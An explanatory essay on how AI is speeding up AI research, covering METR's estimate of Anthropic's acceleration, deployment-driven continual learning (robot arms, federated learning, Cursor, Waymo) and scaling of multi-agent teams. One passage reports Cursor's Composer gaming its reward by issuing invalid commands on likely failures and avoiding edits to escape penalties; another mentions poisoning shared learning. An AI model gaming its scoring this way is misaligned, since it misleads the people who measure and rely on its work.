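In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. An AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. AI also makes producing code so easy that people ask for things they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably did little to make the next model more capable.

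Even if all the code is good, writing it faster speeds up only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days, half of them for coding and half for thinking, discussion and reading results. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, the project takes 5.6 days, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Instantaneous coding would only double the speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

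That calculation may be too strict, because researchers can change how they work when code takes less work to write. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and the two can partly replace each other, 8 times the code gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output per researcher. Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, turns this into software progress about 1.8 times as fast when compute for experiments stays the same. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same function, the effective increase in code is only 4 times, and progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

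Staff surveys give figures between these extremes. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI tools had made them 3 times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had previously reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, objecting to its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no.

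### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether Anthropic's models have been improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this using the company's own data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

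Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

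The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

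METR got a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025 compared with the period that began in March 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

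METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

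Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks among the missing evidence. METR's figure of 80 percent is therefore an informed opinion with little public evidence behind it.

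The published scores allow a partial check on the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. So a jump can explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

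Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

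The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but a doubling due to AI is one of the warning thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold speed

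If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The inference has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose that compute grew 4-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, so that effective compute grew 24-fold. Twice that pace on a logarithmic scale is 24², or 576-fold a year. Compute still supplies a factor of 4, so efficiency has to grow 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times its old pace. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which becomes 2 to 3 after allowing for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
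2. **From software to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. **From starting the acceleration to sustaining it.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and growing compute had made up for this at the old pace, but hiring hasn't sped up to match the new one. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at the higher speed. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason, and stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

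A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration". A tenfold speedup is a stronger claim than saying that AI is worth ten times as many staff, because a team of ten doesn't finish a project ten times as fast as one person.

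Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to METR's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so the match is only weak evidence for that estimate. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research considered a true fourfold acceleration in this sense very unlikely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress in 2026 only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, well below METR's estimate. These specialists may have been too sceptical before the assessment, but their doubts about staff estimates still apply to the 12-fold figure.

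### How much of the credit belongs to compute

The second step assumes that compute for experiments followed its old trend, but Tadepalli argues in his 28 November reply that it probably didn't. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them about K times as much compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for research is a separate budget.

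Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this and compute for 45 percent. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli applies the same split to that 80 percent, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, which puts AI's share below half.

AI can fairly be credited with both the labour and compute parts of Anthropic's speedup, because the company would have had less reason to add compute if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. But a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get only the labour part. If AI made its researchers 2.6 times as productive, its software progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 2.6 times with the extra compute.

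The same correction shrinks Cotra's estimate. This table applies the first two steps to several readings of METR's data, with the growth rates from step 1, and assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration:

| Overall acceleration | Researcher speed-up if research compute stayed on trend | Researcher speed-up if research compute rose in step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
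| 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 2.8 | 18 | 4.2 |

The third step would raise all these figures somewhat, but the tenfold estimate still holds only if we use a high reading of the benchmark data and research compute grew no faster than before.

Tadepalli's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on what a sensible company would do to estimate the growth in research compute. If chips get more expensive as Anthropic buys more of them, or if it has to take them from paying customers, it will add less compute than the formula suggests, and AI's share will go back up. Research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Josh You's figures imply that Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year on average since 2023, but they don't separate research from other uses or show whether growth sped up after October 2025. METR had planned to check how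 Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

Training methods may explain some of the acceleration too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up like this until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. This could be because Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

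This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also shows that a new training method can keep producing faster progress for years, so AI labour isn't needed to explain why the higher pace has lasted. METR had reasons to think that AI now explains most of the higher pace, but those reasons are redacted. Hiring may also have helped. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

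### Faster progress and runaway progress

The public index shows fast progress without a large jump, at least among models that the public can use. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the earlier trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at the old rate. Less than a week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied the record.

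Anthropic's internal index has been rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. The internal and public scores aren't directly comparable, so the difference between their trends doesn't measure how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models are.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a one-time boost or the start of runaway growth. Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year now rises by 30. If AI has given research a fixed boost, the index gains 60 points over the next two years. If instead every 30-point gain makes AI good enough to double the pace again, the first 30 points take a year, the next 30 take six months and the next 30 take three, so in theory the index passes any level within two years. For the first few months, the two cases look almost the same.

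METR's ratio can't distinguish a runaway from a steady speedup, because it compares two straight lines and a runaway would be a curve. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which would be an early sign of continuing acceleration. But the error bars are wide enough that a single steeper line could also fit. Even a straight line on the index can mean very rapid change, because a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

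*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for runaway progress at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the public index. The staff surveys allow a rough check against it. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in March and about a twelvefold one by the autumn. The internal index was rising at 29 points a year, so it gained roughly 17 points in those seven months, and the reported speed-up grew by 6 or 7 percent per point. That is less than half the threshold. The surveys are informal and the two indexes differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests faster progress that still depends on more staff and more chips.

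*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling, part of which may come from compute and training methods, doesn't establish that another will follow. And METR measured well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly mastered. Cotra's extrapolation requires Anthropic's index to be rising much faster well before late 2027. If it is still rising by about 29 points a year at that point, AI will have sped up research without setting off runaway acceleration.

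## 2016 to 2026: machines that learn from one another's deployment

The deployment claim depends on a second feedback loop, which runs through the outside world instead of a laboratory. Many copies of a system do real jobs, and their developer pools their experience to improve every copy. For example, a driverless car in Phoenix could learn from a near miss in Miami.

Most language models take part in this loop only between releases, because their parameters stay frozen in use. A model can pick up a customer's preferences during a conversation, but according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no pathway connects that knowledge to the parameters, so it vanishes when the conversation ends. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, define it as "the ability to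 acquire, retain, and refine knowledge over time". One copy could have this ability without passing anything on to the others, so the deployment claim also requires some way of pooling what the copies learn. There are four main ways:

| Method | What the copies share | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Central retraining on logs | Records of what each copy did and how it turned out | Delay, privacy, forgetting |
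| Reinforcement learning from live use | Scores based on users' reactions | Noisy feedback, models that exploit the scoring |
| Shared memories or skill files | Written notes and instructions | Skills that are hard to put into words |
| Merged weight updates | Changes to the parameters | Copies that have drifted apart, slow connections |

### Robot arms that pooled their attempts

Google tested central retraining on a group of robot arms. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, describe how the arms practised picking household and office objects out of bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at any one time, and they made about 800,000 attempts in two months. People only had to switch on the system and change the objects. The process had four steps:

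1. An arm photographs its bin, moves its gripper and closes it.
2. It checks whether it has caught anything, first by whether the fingers closed fully, and then by dropping the object and comparing pictures of the bin.
3. The researchers train one network on every arm's attempts. Given a picture and a proposed movement, the network predicts the chance of a successful grasp.
4. All the arms use the new network to choose their movements, comparing dozens of options a few times a second.

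The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. The researchers updated the network four times along the way. Afterwards, they trained separate networks on different shares of the data and tested them on unfamiliar objects:

| Attempts used for training | Failed grasps |
|---|---|
| First eighth | 47.5 percent |
| First quarter | 36.7 percent |
| First half | 25.0 percent |
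| All | 17.5 percent |

A system that engineers had designed by hand failed 50.8 percent of the time on the same test. Each doubling of the attempts cut the network's failures by about 28 percent on average. If that trend continued, a 1 percent failure rate would take about 300 million attempts. Ten arms would need more than 60 years to make that many attempts, while 10,000 arms would need less than a month. The number of attempts may not explain the whole trend, because the later attempts also came from more skilful arms and included more pictures each.

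The arms had slightly different camera angles and their grippers wore down unevenly, so the network learned to cope with such differences. But Levine and colleagues didn't expect it to work well on a very different robot, or on shelves, since all the practice had been on flat surfaces. They thought robots doing real jobs would eventually provide the best training data.

A network that trains only on the newest records can lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Google team avoided this by training on all the data collected so far, but that takes more computation as the data grows. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has an interest in that being true, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

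### Phones that pooled what they had learned

Central retraining also requires the developer to hold everyone's records, which is a problem when they include private messages and photographs. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed keeping the records on people's phones and sharing only what the phones had learned from them. They called this federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changed parameters. The server then takes an average:

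new model = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number across all selected phones.

Phones have slow connections and can take part only when charging and on wi-fi, so the researchers wanted to train the model in as few rounds as possible. In their largest test, they used 10 million public posts from a social network and treated each of the more than 500,000 writers as a separate phone, with 200 taking part in each round. Federated averaging took 35 rounds to train a model that guessed the next word correctly 10.5 percent of the time, while a simpler method, in which each phone made only one adjustment per round, took 820.

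Averaging parameters works only if the copies are similar enough. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each from a different random starting point, and their average performed badly. When both began from the same starting point but trained on different examples, the average was better than either one. This partly supports Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that two AIs with different designs would store the same idea in different forms. Copies of one company's model can combine what they learn by averaging, but they can't do this with a rival's model. Even copies from the same starting point can become too different to average well if they train separately for too long between rounds of averaging.

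Adding phones also brought smaller and smaller gains. In one of the digit tests, the model needed 316 rounds with one phone per round, 87 with ten and 70 with a hundred.

Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy either. With some simple language models, an update shows exactly which words a person has typed. Combining many people's updates makes it harder to work out what any one person typed, but McMahan and colleagues wanted stronger protection.

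### A coding model that learns from its users

The clearest measured gains from live use come from Cursor, a tool for writing software. One of its models, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns users' reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, the model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when a user rejects one, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

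0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a suggestion is worth making only if p is above 25 percent.

The method works properly only with reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' reactions and prepares the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

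By early 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In a comparison test on live users, Composer's edits stayed in their code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

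These gains came from deployment and reached every user of the model, so the feedback loop works. But they are small, and they reflect how well the model suits Cursor's customers rather than its general ability. Cursor measured them itself and gave no margins of error. People accept or reject an edit for many reasons, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data.

Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Fast updates spread mistakes like these as quickly as improvements, so someone has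 to watch for them.

### Waymo's shared driver

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows what a shared program can do in the physical world. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance. The human figure includes the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and without them the reduction would be about 74 percent.

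An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found similar results, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, though in Austin they did worse than human drivers.

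Waymo's figures indicate that its cars are safer than human drivers, but don't clearly show that they are getting safer with experience. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles, and the same figure after 220 million. If the human crash rate was similar throughout, the cars' lead over people between the two reports was about the same as before. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries grew from 92 to 95 percent, but the fleet has had only about three such crashes, so chance could easily explain the change.

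Even so, the cars may still be learning. Waymo has been adding new places, where driving may be harder. About half of the remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and better software can't always stop someone else from hitting a Waymo from behind. But the public figures provide little evidence that more driving is still making each mile safer, and they don't separate the effect of driving experience from that of Waymo's other engineering work.

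Cars that run the same program also share its faults. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and there had been a separate incident with Highway Patrol vehicles on another freeway. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. They had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo then kept operating on city streets but paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

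An unusual road closure might confuse only one human driver in a thousand, but if a thousand cars run the same program and it mishandles the closure, nearly all of them may make the mistake. A good fix can reach the whole fleet just as quickly, but the developer has to find one first, and the steps Waymo took after May didn't solve the problem. The crash comparison doesn't capture this kind of failure, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

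### Patel's argument

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that deployment could itself lead to superintelligence. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn as they go. They build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements.
2. Language models can't do this. Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to use them for jobs such as tidying transcripts, but he still hired people because the models never learned his preferences.
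3. Once models can learn on the job, copies of one model will do different jobs all over the economy and pool what they learn. A single AI will then be "basically learning how to do every single job in the world".
4. Such an AI might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody finds a better algorithm after that.

If a million copies of an AI each work for one day, they gather about 4,000 working years of experience. An AI that could learn from all of it would have far more practice in most jobs than any person gets in a lifetime. If it learned from that practice about as well as people do, a low-level superintelligence seems plausible.

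Step 4 requires no new algorithms, but step 3 requires an important one, so the argument gives some support to the claim that AGI is mainly a software problem. It also suggests that progress might not be gradual. If a complete method for continual learning appeared tomorrow, companies could add it to millions of copies already running, and Patel expected that solving continual learning would bring a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models. But he thought companies would release flawed early versions first, which would give people plenty of warning.

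Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that his own even-odds date was the end of 2028, because he expected automated AI research to find a way to do this sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2026, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something that had yet to arrive.

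Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but questioned how fast step 4 would be. Current models need more examples than people do and are worse at judging whether they have done something well. He thought ordinary progress could narrow these gaps. But if learning from few examples takes a lot of compute, it would be expensive for millions of copies to do it. The deployment loop would then depend on hardware too, and superintelligence might not follow quickly.

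Patel's August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* described a model that changes every day based on millions of sessions of work. He wrote that updating one customer's copy is easier than merging many changed copies into the main model, though he expected companies to solve the merging problem eventually. Separate copies are also expensive to run. He estimated that chips work efficiently only when thousands of requests use the same parameters at once, so a person with a private version might pay more than 100 times as much for compute. Large organisations could afford their own versions because they have many employees and agents.

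Pooling would also create new risks. Someone could deliberately feed the model misleading experiences, and a hidden flaw planted by one user could spread to everyone. A safety test before release would become less useful, because the model would keep changing afterwards. Patel suggested monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

### Whether better notes would be enough

Developers can already pool lessons between copies of a model without changing its parameters. One copy writes down what it has learned, and others read the notes before they start work. A skill file holds such notes for one kind of task, such as preparing a particular report. The method is fast, and people can check a note or delete a bad one much more easily than they can find a fault in billions of parameters.

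Patel doubts that written notes are enough to pass on a skill. He imagines a series of students who each try to play the saxophone, leave after making a mistake, and write notes for the next student. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement after summarising its session, because the summary had left out the reason for the improvement.

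Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that this is mostly a "systems problem". In his view, AI doesn't have to learn as people do. Developers can instead give models much more of a worker's documents and history, let them search it for what they need, and have them reason about it for longer. He noted that everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into the context (the text a model can process at once) of some models in 2025. He expected better tools for this in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

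This answer seems good for Patel's podcast, where most of the missing knowledge is about one person's taste, but less convincing for a model that is supposed to learn every job. Suppose each copy produces 100,000 tokens of useful records a day. A million-token context would hold ten days of one copy's records, but a million copies would fill it 100,000 times a day. Search helps only if the system can tell which few notes matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple while Claude ignored it, though it also predicts that models will get better at using their notes. Lambert also acknowledged that his kind of continual learning might not produce what AI leaders call superintelligence.

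### How quickly experience adds up

Some lessons take a long time to learn, however many copies of an AI are working. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become good at most tasks without practising them, and that the necessary records usually don't exist. Much has been written about running a company, but very little of it records each decision and its result. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because a simulator would have to know in advance how customers and competitors will behave. Superintelligence would therefore have to wait for "laborious, painful and expensive" deployment. Reed treats programming as an exception and admits that he makes his claims boldly and often flippantly.

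If he is right, the deployment claim and the gradualness claim support each other. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows more than 1,700 rounds of learning a year, because users react to an edit within about an hour. If a business strategy takes two years to succeed or fail, a decade allows only five rounds. A million copies could try a million strategies at once, but none could use the results for two years.

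The millionth copy may also have little left to learn. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggested that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand much less. He thought the gains might follow a power law, as gains from training compute do. If consulting followed the same pattern as Google's robot arms, each halving of the error rate would take about four times as much experience.

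This affects how large a lead one company could build. In December 2025 Patel expected that no company would pull far ahead, because rivals would see how an early version worked and copy it. By August 2026 he thought the best model would attract the most users, learn the most from them, and increase its lead. Both could be partly true, since a rival can copy a method of learning more easily than another company's private records. But if the robot-arm pattern held, a company with four times as much experience as its rival would make half as many errors, so a large lead in customers would bring a much smaller lead in ability.

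A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast answered that many jobs have long tails, meaning many different rare situations that a worker still has to handle. Extra copies matter much more for these situations. If something happens once in a million sessions and each copy does ten sessions a day, a thousand copies will encounter it about once every 100 days, while a million copies will encounter it ten times a day. But encountering a situation doesn't guarantee learning to handle it. Waymo knew about its problem with construction zones in May, and its cars were driving into them again by November.

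## 2023 to 2026: many agents on one problem, and how they compare with human experts

Pooling experience improves every copy of a model over time. Developers can also get more out of a model without teaching it anything, by running many copies on one problem at once.

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it asks for, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to it. A group of agents usually has four parts:

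1. A coordinator reads the task and splits it into pieces.
2. Workers take a piece each and work at the same time.
3. Checkers test the results and send faulty ones back. A checker can be another agent or an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests.
4. A shared record, often a folder of files or a message board, holds the finished pieces and the state of the project.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided a small program into eight modules and gave one to each programmer. No agent could read another's reasoning, so information passed between them only through the manager's instructions and the shared files. A group like this has far more working time than a single agent, but no member knows everything the group knows.

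### Patchwork AGI and collectives of AGIs

A group of AI agents might become generally intelligent before any single model does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility patchwork AGI. In their example, a coordinator must produce a financial report that no single agent can write. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, a third runs code to find trends, and the coordinator combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, which leaves room for cheaper specialists. Their hypothesis builds on Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, but they worry most about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it.

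Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better coordinator. The sudden version resembles a hardware overhang, since the agents and machines already exist and only a way to organise them is missing. The change might also be hard to notice, so they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many subjects that none of their members can solve alone. A separate question is whether a group has goals of its own. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as one agent if we can correctly predict what it does by assuming that it acts rationally toward a goal.

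Genewein and colleagues start from a later point, when single models have already reached human level, and treat groups of them as one of four routes to superintelligence. A research institute can solve problems that no individual scientist can, and a group of AIs would have some advantages over an institute. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. They left open whether near-identical models can match what human organisations gain from having different specialists. This matters here because most of the groups that researchers tested in 2026 were copies of one model.

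### Why the gains level off

Suppose a job takes one agent about 100 hours. Ten of those hours have to happen in sequence, the other 90 can be divided evenly, and each agent in the group adds 0.1 hours of messages that everyone has to deal with. The time for n agents is then

time = 10 + 90/n + 0.1n.

| Agents | Sequential work (hours) | Divided work | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
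| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 20.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 110.1 |

Thirty agents are the best number here, and a thousand are slower than one. Real work doesn't divide so evenly. *SquidAgent* (2026) therefore counts the slowest worker's time, plus the overhead of workers rediscovering what others already know and making their pieces fit together. A coordinator should split a job only if this total is lower than it would be for doing the pieces one after another. In tests on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent fell as the group grew to about eight members, then rose.

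Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If n agents estimate a quantity and average their answers, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies count as about nine independent estimates, and no number of copies counts as more than ten. At 0.5, the limit is two.

Copies that think alike can also get in one another's way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine identical agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 on average. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Even an arbitrary difference helped the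 copies avoid making the same choice. Agents running on another model, Haiku, all chose the same option whatever number they had.

Some of these limits don't apply to problems whose answers a program can check. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99 percent for 500. With 500 attempts, a program that can recognise a correct answer will therefore nearly always find one, even though the model nearly always fails on a single attempt. Without such a program, there is no good way to find the right answer among the 500, and a vote will usually favour a common mistake. Even with a checker, the system fails if every copy of the model misses the same idea.

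### Teams and single agents with equal compute

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single agents on equal budgets in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, because its members could study different sources at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to different agents, although any one agent could check both immediately, and spent much of its budget on messages. Teams also did slightly worse at fixing software.

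Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the share of tasks that went wrong rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The models tested are now old, with none newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A more recent experiment favours teams, though only on problems with an automatic scorer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours each. They ran 100 separate agents and kept the best result, ran one team of 100, or ran ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. Team members could read and post on a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work.

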